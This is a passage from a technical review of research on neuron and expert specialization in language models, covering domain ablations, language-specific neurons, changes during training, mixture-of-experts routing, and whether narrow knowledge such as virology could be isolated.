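| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, which raises the overall average. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower that average from 25.9 to about 19. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

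The size of the drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing activations with those from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. Damage to other domains also shrank, so the pattern remained. But deleting neurons means setting them to zero, so deleting the top 0.1% would leave most of the ability intact.

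Deleting more neurons did more damage, but the damage was less specific. With the original kind of ablation, deleting 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of 0.1% raised the drop within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar wording, which could produce shared neurons even without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by automatically grouping the tasks, separately by neuron overlap and by prompt similarity. The neuron-based groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The prompt-based groups scored at most 0.39.

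As another control, the researchers ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which can do the language tasks but fails at reasoning. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but that ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that the separation between kinds of reasoning isn't simply built into the prompts. It doesn't show that small models organize reasoning differently, because a model that can't solve a problem has no successful method that attribution could identify.

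### Separate neurons for languages, but not for subjects

Armstrong and colleagues used smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and chose neurons by how active they were. For subjects, they sorted questions from standard tests into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the words of a question. They left out the answer choices because, in a pilot, activations had reflected the letter the model was about to pick more than the question's subject.

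They then calculated each neuron's share for each domain, the selectivity measure described earlier. For subjects, the highest share was below 0.39 for 99% of neurons, and no neuron passed the threshold of 0.60. For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed it.

The damage matrices show the damage from zeroing the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for one domain, minus the damage from removing random neurons. Damage is measured in percentage points of accuracy for subjects and in nats of loss for languages and code.

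| Domains | Average damage to the matching domain | Average damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 12.1 to 18.1 points | 3.1 to 7.6 points |
| Languages and code | 1.82 to 3.37 nats | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

A 3.37-nat rise in loss cuts the probability of the right token to about 1/29 of its previous value, on average. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where loss rose by 8.58 nats on Chinese text but only 0.013 on English.

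Armstrong and colleagues call the subject matrices flat, despite ratios of up to 2.4. They also describe the subject damage as no different from random at every number of neurons they removed, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 12 to 18 points beyond random. The two rows of the table are also hard to compare, because accuracy on a multiple-choice exam can't fall far below guessing, while loss has no upper limit.

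Choosing neurons for their preference for one domain over the others makes the sets nearly disjoint from the start, so low overlap doesn't show whether the model needs them for different things. Only the effects of damaging them show that. The paper presents the low overlap between the sets of language neurons (at most 0.3%) as further evidence of separation, but the subject sets barely overlapped either (at most 1.6%), and two random sets of this size would overlap by about 1%.

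The paper's list of contributions puts the language damage from removing 2% of neurons at about 94% of the maximum, but its results section gives an average of 72%. Both figures suggest that a small group of neurons matters a great deal, but a developer who relied on the higher one might overestimate how much damage removing them would do.

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the patterns of correlation between neurons' activity on different subjects. The patterns for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated with each other at above 0.98 and with law's at below 0.95. Although these differences are small, a simple classifier could identify the subject.

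Removing the code neurons also damages mathematics, which the almost perfectly clean damage matrix for languages and code does not include. When Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English, removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons made little difference in two models and lowered the score by 13 points in the third.

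Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to how separate the domains are in the training data. Chinese and English words rarely require the same prediction, while biology and physics texts use much of the same English. This fits the earlier argument that a token is usually in only one language, which slightly favors separate units. But the researchers examined finished models and did not vary the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

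### Does a model need its language neurons?

Armstrong and colleagues' results add to an existing dispute over language-specific neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, identified such neurons by how often they are active. If pₖ is the fraction of tokens in language k for which a neuron's activation is above zero, and qₖ is pₖ divided by the sum of these fractions over all languages, the neuron's score is

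H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

A low score means that one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity. With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores 1.95. One active for 60% of Chinese tokens and 1% of tokens in every other language scores 0.47.

The researchers took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, excluding those that were rarely active in any language. They worked mainly with models that had been pretrained but not trained further, so their results bear directly on what pretraining produces. Setting one language's neurons to zero raised the loss mostly for that language and also made the model's written answers worse. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, removing the Chinese neurons lowered another model's grade for answers in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were less separate.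 Removing the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

A model that writes poorly in a language may still understand it. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to two newer models and tested whether they could judge if one sentence follows from another. Zeroing the language neurons in Llama 3.1 clearly raised the loss but lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points in Vietnamese, 0.6 in Hindi and 1.5 in Urdu. The researchers concluded that zeroing these neurons does little harm to task performance.

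Their own results for a second task suggest the opposite. The model had to answer a question using a passage in the same language, and was scored on exact matches. Llama 3.1's score fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. The drops in Mistral Nemo were larger. Both results could be right, because judging whether one sentence follows from another only requires choosing among three labels, while this task requires producing words in the language.

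Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that activity is the wrong basis for choosing neurons. They instead work backward from the model's output through the layers to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the prediction. They then choose neurons whose contributions are unusually high on a few examples in one language. The table shows LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy after removing neurons chosen in different ways. All three tests offer four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

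| Neurons removed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by responsibility | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Same number at random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by activity | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by responsibility | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Same number at random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

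Removing neurons chosen by activity made almost no difference to these tests. Removing Vietnamese neurons chosen by responsibility lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, but it also lowered the English score by 10.6. For Chinese, removing neurons chosen by responsibility hurt the score less than removing random ones. Le and Li therefore have good evidence that a neuron's activity doesn't always reflect its importance, but the neurons their method selects are only partly specific to a language. The model also scored close to chance in Chinese and Vietnamese before any neurons were removed, so these tests could miss moderate damage.

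Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Language neurons chosen by activity matter a great deal for predicting and writing text in a language, but much less for choosing among a few answers. Their location supports this, since Tang and colleagues found most of them in the first and last few layers, where a model takes in and produces words, and few in between. Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the last layers. A model may therefore have separate neurons for Chinese input and output and still use shared ones to process the content.

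### Why the two studies differ

Han and colleagues' results showed no clear trend between 24 and 123 billion parameters in the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them. The lowest ratio, 3.5, occurred at both 24 and 70 billion, and the highest, 5.9, at 32 billion. This is some evidence against larger models being more specialized, which might otherwise explain why the results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues, who tested much smaller models.

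Armstrong and colleagues report that language damage grew with model size, from 1.82 nats at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.19 at 3 billion and 3.37 at 7 billion. But the three models come from different developers and were trained on different data. The largest model's figure also depends heavily on Chinese. Without Chinese, its average for the other three domains is about 1.6 nats, below the smallest model's average for all four.

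The way the researchers chose neurons probably matters more. Averaging activity over a whole text can hide a neuron that responds to only a few words. For example, a neuron might have a background activation of 0.1 on every word, rising to 3 only for biomedical terms that make up 2% of biomedical text. Its average would be 0.158 for biomedicine and 0.1 for each of the other three subjects. Its share for biomedicine would then be 0.158/0.458 = 0.34, below the 0.60 threshold, even though it responds only to biomedical terms. A neuron that responded just as strongly to half of all Chinese words would have a share of 0.84. The method is therefore much better at detecting neurons for languages than neurons for subjects.

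Attribution avoids this problem because it covers only the point where the model gives its answer and excludes activity that doesn't affect that answer. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models too, neurons chosen by importance overlapped more within a domain than across domains in all 24 settings tested.

Even so, neurons chosen by average activity can show some separation between subjects. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used an earlier version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Armstrong and colleagues tested. They compared each neuron's activity on one kind of text with its activity on a broad mixture, then removed the most distinctive neurons until the model's next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%. The table gives the remaining accuracy,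 as a percentage of the original, on three kinds of text and three college exams.

| Neurons removed | Physics text | Chemistry text | Biology text | Physics exam | Chemistry exam | Biology exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 96 | 98 | 73 | 78 | 98 |
| Chemistry | 98 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Biology | 98 | 96 | 78 | 90 | 108 | 75 |

The researchers fixed in advance how much performance on the matching text would drop, so the evidence for separation is that performance on the other texts barely dropped. All three texts are in English and come from the same collection of instruction data, so language and style are unlikely to explain the difference. The exams showed only partial separation, since removing the physics neurons lowered the chemistry score as much as removing the chemistry neurons did. The exam scores are also noisy, as the rise to 108% shows.

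This result weakens the case that models of this size have no neurons specialized by subject. It also suggests that exams understate specialization, perhaps because a model that has lost some chemistry knowledge can still work out many answers from physics. However, the separation between kinds of text is not reliable. Removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while removing the neurons chosen for the proceedings left it at 78%. Some of the overlap between kinds of text also exists before training.

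In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) found another sign that different topics need different neurons. They sped up a model by keeping only the neurons that were most active at the start of a text. When the text moved to a new topic, the reduced model became incoherent, while the full model did not. The new topic evidently needed some of the removed neurons, though they may also serve many other topics.

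The choice of domains probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Han and colleagues separated tasks by the operation they require, such as adding numbers or inferring someone's feelings. Exam questions in biology and history differ in content but require much the same operation, recalling a fact and picking an answer. The studies agree where their domains are most similar. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code share many neurons, and Armstrong and colleagues found that removing code neurons impairs performance on mathematics. The studies used different models and different ways of choosing neurons, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

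To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same models, with domains defined both by operation and by subject. It would also help to use models that have only been pretrained, because both August studies used models further trained to follow instructions, which can change how much particular neurons matter. Le and Li identified English neurons in a pretrained model and found that removing them lowered its English test score by 11 points, while removing the same neurons from the chat version lowered the score by 3. For Vietnamese, the drops were 15 and 12 points.

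### A subject as narrow as virology

Virology has few of the features associated with separate neurons in these studies. Its texts use the same language as the rest of biology, and answering a question about a virus requires much the same operation as answering one about a bacterium. Armstrong and colleagues found no strongly selective neurons even for the broad biomedical group, though their measure could easily miss neurons that respond only to a few technical terms.

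When Pochinkov and colleagues removed the neurons for medical research papers, accuracy fell to 65% of its original level on a professional medicine exam, but only to 92% on a virology exam. The virology scores look too noisy to support any conclusion about where that knowledge is, since removing the neurons for a company's emails lowered virology accuracy further, to 87%. The researchers also did not try to find neurons for virology itself.

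Single facts may be no easier to delete than whole subjects. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that handle one type of fact. Switching off more of these neurons made the model lose more facts, but some facts took far more neurons to remove than others. If knowledge about dangerous viruses is stored the same way, removing a few neurons would leave some of it behind, and removing enough to eliminate it would risk damaging other biology knowledge that depends on the same neurons.

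## How does specialization change with training and with model size?

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find out when its specialized neurons appeared and whether more training would have separated them further. They can't determine either from the finished model alone.

### The first 165 steps

The published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, are too far apart to show the earliest changes. They cover step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and then every thousandth step (*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, 2026). Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, therefore trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia from scratch and measured it at every step.

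They used the same attribution method as Han and colleagues, on eight language tasks, four physical reasoning tasks and two social reasoning tasks. For each task they took the 983 neurons with the highest scores, which is 1% of the total, and compared two tasks by

overlap = (number of neurons in both sets) / 983

Two random sets would have an overlap of about 1%.

Most of the analysis concerns three nearly identical grammar tasks, in which the model has to choose a noun that agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". One task uses regular nouns (book, books), another uses irregular nouns (child, children), and the third puts an adjective before the noun. After the first training step, the adjective task overlapped with the other two by an average of 4.2%, which Li and Li used as a baseline. Before training, when the weights were still random, the regular and irregular tasks already overlapped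 by 15.3%, or 3.6 times the baseline.

An untrained network knows no grammar, so this overlap has to come from the prompts and the architecture. It likely arises because Li and Li score neurons at the last word of the prompt. In the regular and irregular tasks, that word is "this" in one version and "these" in the other, so neurons that respond differently to the two words score highly in both tasks. In the adjective task, the last word is the adjective, which is the same in both versions. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so neurons in the first layer receive only the current word, and in the adjective task their activity would be identical in both versions and their scores would be zero.

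Li and Li did find scores of exactly zero there, while the other two tasks had about 40% of their top neurons in the first layer. They do not settle on a cause. In one of their tests, inserting a random word before the noun did not remove the first-layer neurons. This counts against the explanation, though it could still hold if the two versions of each prompt got different random words.

If it does hold, the baseline is low partly because the adjective task can't share any first-layer neurons with the other two. Either way, a high overlap between two nearly identical grammar tasks is no evidence that whole domains, such as language and physical reasoning, are separate before training. In untrained T5 models, Zhang and colleagues found that the top neurons for two of their tests overlapped by only about 1%, the level expected by chance, even when the tests were of the same type. They chose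 neurons by how well each neuron's activity predicted the answer, and most of their tests concerned different words. Overlap before training therefore seems to depend on the prompts and on how researchers choose neurons.

### Two jumps, in one domain

Once training began, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps. It then rose by 6.7 points between steps 18 and 19 and kept rising unevenly through about step 25. It stayed between 24% and 44% until step 80, when it rose by 15.4 points, to between 53% and 61%. In the other run, the jumps came at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75.

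Li and Li put the second jump at 20 standard deviations relative to the stable first 17 steps, but at only 6 relative to the whole run. They also report an unexplained fall and recovery of almost the same size at steps 114 to 116. The learning rate was increasing throughout, and they did not test other learning-rate schedules, so they can't rule it out as a cause of the jumps.

The set of shared neurons kept changing as it grew. Only 165 neurons were in it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered or left it at least three times.

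Both jumps occurred only in language, the one domain the model was clearly learning. Loss on the physical reasoning tasks barely fell, from 5.5 to 5.1 over 85 steps. These tasks overlapped with each other about as much as with tasks from other domains, with a typical ratio of 1.02. Two of them briefly overlapped more around step 20, when the ratio reached 1.65. Li and Li suggest that overlap rises above the baseline only in domains the model is learning.

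The evidence fits that hypothesis but is thin. The language evidence comes from one pair of grammar tasks, while the physical reasoning evidence is an average over all the tasks. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both. The model also made almost no progress on the adjective task while it was learning the other two, which shows that a domain isn't learned all at once.

The study covers 165 training steps, or about 346 million tokens, which is roughly 0.1% of the 143,000 steps and 300 billion tokens that Saha and colleagues give for a complete run of this model. Its two runs, which differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other ways, are too few to establish when such jumps normally happen. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia runs at each size and found that the same ability appeared at different times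 depending on the random starting weights.

### What untrained overlap means for finished models

Li and Li modeled their tasks on those of Han and colleagues, so their result affects how to interpret Han and colleagues' maps of much larger models. In a fully trained model, two tasks may share high-scoring neurons because the model solves them in the same way or because the prompts contain the same words. Some of the 12.9% overlap that Han and colleagues found within domains may come from shared words. Li and Li's figures can't be used to estimate how much, because they are based on a larger share of neurons and a different formula.

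The physical reasoning tasks are some evidence that similar prompts alone don't create a group of shared neurons for each domain. Pythia couldn't do these tasks, and despite their similar prompts, they didn't form such a group, apart from the brief rise around step 20.

Han and colleagues used GPT-2 small as a control. Its reasoning domains were much less separate than those of the large models, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the whole map. They could still explain part of it, because even in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. But it is unclear how much of that extra sharing comes from the prompts. GPT-2 may have learned to recognize arithmetic without learning to do it, and recognizing it could involve dedicated neurons.

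A better control would be an untrained copy of each large model, given the same prompts. The copy would have no knowledge, so any overlap in it would come from the prompts and the method. This control could still underestimate how much overlap they produce, since training may strengthen the neurons' responses to particular words.

Ablation avoids part of the problem because it measures lost performance, and an untrained model has none to lose. But replacing the activity of neurons that distinguish "this" from "these" would damage both grammar tasks, even if the model used entirely different methods to choose regular and irregular nouns. The damage would show only that both tasks need the same input, not that they share a method.

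### From separate languages to shared concepts

Longer training can also make neurons less specialized. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed individual concepts through the training of three multilingual models. Two were open BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The third was their own 257-million-parameter model, which they trained on 16 languages and saved much more often during training.

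One study of BLOOM models used sentences containing a concept, such as "earthquake", and sentences without it, all translated into each language. It scored every neuron by how well its activity separated the two kinds of sentence, then compared the 500 best neurons for the same concept in different languages. In the smaller model, which the study examined most closely, the overlap was low at step 1,000 and rose until about one sixth of these neurons were the same for an average pair of languages. Chance would give less than 1%. Most of the increase came by step 100,000, and the model changed little between then and step 400,000. The larger model followed the same pattern.

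Most of the sharing was in the middle layers. At step 1,000, a probe could identify a text's language well from any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but was still high in the last layers. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that Spanish and Chinese neurons are mainly in the last layers.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They found the 500 best neurons for a concept using only Spanish text, fixed them at values typical of that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, it mostly wrote in Spanish. At step 400,000, it mostly wrote in English, and the example for "earthquake" described earthquakes in Japan. This suggests that the neurons had come to represent the concept without tying it to Spanish, although the switch to English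 is limited evidence because a model trained largely on English may write in English by default. Neurons chosen from Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, found a similar sequence with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of Japanese-English models and called a feature language-specific if more than 90% of its strong activations came from one language. The table describes a middle layer of their largest model (3.7 billion parameters).

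| Training tokens so far | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | Active in both languages, with no clear meaning |
| 400 million to 4 billion | Specific to one language, with a clear meaning |
| More than 4 billion | Increasingly active in both languages, with the same meaning in each |

One late feature responded to both "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. These features are directions in the activations, so they do not show that single neurons came to respond to both languages.

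The researchers then took features from the finished model and added them to a checkpoint from about 40 billion tokens into training. Perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, fell from 22.43 to 22.28 with English features, 22.17 with Japanese features and 21.96 with bilingual features. The benefit was small, but bilingual features helped more in both languages than features specific to either one.

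In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li's longest run ended at 346 million tokens, when the features in Inaba and colleagues' model still had no clear meaning. The models differ, so the stages may not line up exactly, but separation early in training is a poor guide to the finished model.

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) offers further evidence that models at first learn languages separately. It compared multilingual models that shared one set of tokens across all languages with models that used a completely separate set for each, at sizes from 87 to 620 million parameters. The difference in loss between the two kinds of model shrank quickly during training, which the paper interprets as a sign that even the models with shared tokens were learning each language largely by itself. The paper does not claim that this holds for larger models.

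Concepts shared across languages would make hazardous knowledge easier for developers to remove, because deleting the neurons for a dangerous technique in English would also affect it in Spanish. But with an overlap of one sixth, most of the best neurons for a concept differ between languages, so a developer who searched only in English could miss many of them. The same process might also make hazardous knowledge harder to isolate. If training merges two languages because they express the same ideas, it may also merge dangerous virology with the ordinary biology it relies on, though none of these studies tested that.

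### Stable separation, changing neurons

The amount of separation between domains can stay constant while the neurons responsible for it change. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the neurons of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, by the size of their contribution on each domain over the course of pretraining. After 20 billion tokens, the top neurons for two samples from the same domain already overlapped far more than those for samples from different domains, and they continued to do so for the rest of pretraining. But the rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337, where 1 would mean an identical order. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in T5, where the roles of neuron groups stabilized long before those of single neurons.

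Some neurons become more specialized as training continues. *TopK Language Models* (2025) shows one that gradually came to respond strongly and selectively to the word "work", though this is a single example.

A developer would therefore have to locate a subject's neurons late in pretraining. Their rankings seem to change less in later training. In OLMoE, the rankings before and after the model was trained to follow instructions had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.85 in Instella, another open model, so it would be safer to repeat the search before release. These rankings measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, and a large contribution doesn't prove that the model needs the neuron for that subject.

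### What changes with size

Inaba and colleagues compared five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus, and found that larger models developed more bilingual features in their middle layers. They cite a study of neurons that found the same trend. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that languages merge because a model has too little capacity to store each concept separately in every language, but if that were the main cause, smaller models should share more. Models may have to learn to share concepts across languages, and larger models may learn this better. However, Inaba and colleagues used autoencoders with the same number of features for every model, which could have affected the comparison.

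Larger models therefore seem to specialize less by language in the middle layers, where a model represents meaning. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may specialize more at the output, although the three models they compared had different training data.

Separation between kinds of thinking probably grows until a model can do the tasks involved. Li and Li report no separate group of neurons for physical reasoning tasks in Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but they do report one at 2.8 billion. They describe the 2.8-billion result as relayed evidence and have only planned their own experiments at that size. Han and colleagues saw no clear trend among their much larger models. In the comparison of ten Pythia runs, larger models also learned abilities earlier on average, so testing two sizes at the same training step partly compares how much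 each has learned.

None of these size comparisons covers academic subjects, let alone one as narrow as virology. A proper test would require training models of several sizes on the same data and measuring, at several checkpoints, how much removing each subject's neurons hurts performance on the other subjects. That takes a lot of computation, and even much narrower studies examine fewer checkpoints for larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how attention heads handle words with several meanings, covered all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia but only 20 for the 410-million-parameter version.

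The largest dense model whose neurons these studies followed through training has about 7 billion parameters, while the largest finished model in Han and colleagues' study has 123 billion. No one has measured how specialization develops during the training of today's most capable models, whose developers do not publish checkpoints.

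## Do mixture-of-experts models divide their experts by subject?

Mixture-of-experts models offer a natural test of whether pretraining separates subjects, because their experts are separate units from the start and a router learns during training which experts should process each token. The architecture allows the router to send biology to one group of experts and law to another. Since an expert receives only the tokens routed to it, it could in principle devote all its capacity to one subject.

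### Routing and load balancing

Every layer has its own experts and its own router. In the Mixtral model, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, the router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights gᵢ that sum to 1. The layer then outputs

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the two chosen experts. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, and each token uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Many newer models have 64 or more smaller experts per layer.

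Without any correction, a router tends to favor a few experts. Those experts get more training and attract still more tokens, while the rest learn little. Uneven use also slows training, because developers usually spread the experts over many processors. They therefore add a load-balancing loss to the usual pretraining loss:

L_balance = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert.

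Suppose a layer has four experts and the router sends each token to one of them, with a probability near 1 for the chosen expert. It splits a document of code evenly between experts 1 and 2, and an equally long legal document evenly between experts 3 and 4. Over both documents together, every f and P is about 0.25, so the loss is about 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1, the value for perfect balance. For either document alone, the loss is about 4 × (2 × 0.25) = 2. If the training software computes the loss one document at a time, the router can lower it only by spreading each document over all four experts.

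Many developers do something close to this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software balances the experts within each micro-batch, the few passages of text that one processor handles at a time. They instead combined the counts fᵢ from many processors. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 passages instead of 2 lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.20. Balancing over small random samples of tokens from the whole batch worked almost as well, so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

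Experts also became more specialized. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens from code or mathematics. With the wider balancing, many received over 20% of the mathematics tokens, and several kinds of Chinese text were routed to the same experts, which received few code tokens. Qiu and colleagues counted only how often the router selected each expert, which shows selectivity but not whether the model depends on those experts.

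*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It writes each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all tokens in a batch and ξ is specific to each token. Since μ pushes every token toward the same experts, the balancing loss trains the router to ignore it. In a micro-batch about one subject, μ probably includes the subject, so the router would learn to ignore the information it needs to divide experts by subject. The proof uses a simplified loss, and the researchers did not train models to test this explanation.

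Some developers balance experts without an extra loss by adjusting each expert's score according to how often the router has been choosing it, as in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Batch size still matters with this method. Qiu and colleagues lowered perplexity from 8.52 to 8.08 by balancing over 512 passages instead of 4.

### Words, syntax and subjects

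Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy and found no obvious ones. They used the Pile, a collection of text sorted by source, and counted how often each expert processed tokens from each source. The counts were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems.

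Syntax had a clearer effect. For example, the router sent the indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. In a middle layer, neighboring tokens shared an expert 62% to 67% of the time, compared with the 46% expected by chance. Neighboring tokens are usually different words, so context probably influences routing too.

*OpenMoE* (2024) found that its router sent a given token to the same few experts in almost any context. One expert handled "have", "has" and "had". Another received much of the code and mathematics because it handled equals signs and line breaks. The routing became fixed early in training and stayed the same even when the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20%. Natural languages were divided more clearly among the experts, as they are among the neurons of dense models.

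Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found more specialization by subject in OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. If the model routed tokens evenly, each expert would receive 12.5% of a domain's tokens, but one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv. Mixtral showed little specialization by the same measure. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a trained dense model, which would have kept them similar.

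Even in OLMoE, subject is hard to separate from vocabulary. One expert in a middle layer handled family words such as "grandmother" and "daughter" and was among the most active on books. Another handled units of measurement, which probably explains why it was active on both arXiv papers and code.

Many tokens also belong to no particular subject. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) mixed Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts and trained a classifier to identify the language from each token. The classifier was right only 79% of the time, and the paper notes that digits, punctuation and names appear in every language. English texts on biology and law share far more tokens than those languages do, so a router that relies mostly on the current token has little basis for separating them.

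### A shared core or many small specialties

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives much of the routing weight on every subject. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into nine groups and averaged the routing weights for each group in three models. In the layers they list, between two and five experts received 30% to 70% of the total weight whatever the subject. When they switched off the committee in a single layer of one model, the model's accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, mainly because it often gave no answer.

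These results probably overstate how much different subjects rely on the same experts. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt, which is likely to be similar for every multiple-choice question. They also did not compare the damage from switching off the committee with the damage from switching off other experts, so the committee may not be uniquely important.

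Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing can change a great deal once a model starts to answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used nearly the same experts when reading a difficult exam question as when reading a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The two sets of experts diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question.

They argue that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors. The router's scores are Px, where P is a matrix, so for any two tokens

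‖Px₁ − Px₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts, while tokens with different vectors may or may not share experts. On this account, experts can divide by subject only if the model's vectors already do. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer, but to increasingly different ones in later layers. This conflicts with the result in *OpenMoE*, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to too little training.

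They also compared solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than a single model's solutions to different problems shared. Routing evidently depends on how a text is written as well as what it is about. But every problem was mathematical, so the comparison doesn't show whether mathematics and biology use different experts.

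In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in tasks much narrower than a subject, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert handles several unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. In both models tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert devoted to a single topic and about 17 for random features.

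Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they rarely appear together, which is also why rarely active features share dimensions in the toy models of superposition. If they are right, deleting an expert could remove part of a model's knowledge of virology along with knowledge of something as remote as tax law, while leaving the rest of its virology knowledge in other experts.

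*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* helps reconcile these findings by identifying neurons specific to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. In six models, the most important 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% within a domain and 15% to 24% across domains. Most experts contained important neurons for several domains, but in unequal numbers. For a given domain, on average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons important only to that domain, and the router sent those experts a larger share of the domain's tokens.

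Part of this link arises because the method scores a neuron higher when the router uses its expert more. After correcting for this, the link was weaker but still present in every model. The format of the text also affected which neurons scored highest. Multiple-choice questions and longer texts with the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for samples in the same format.

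### EMO

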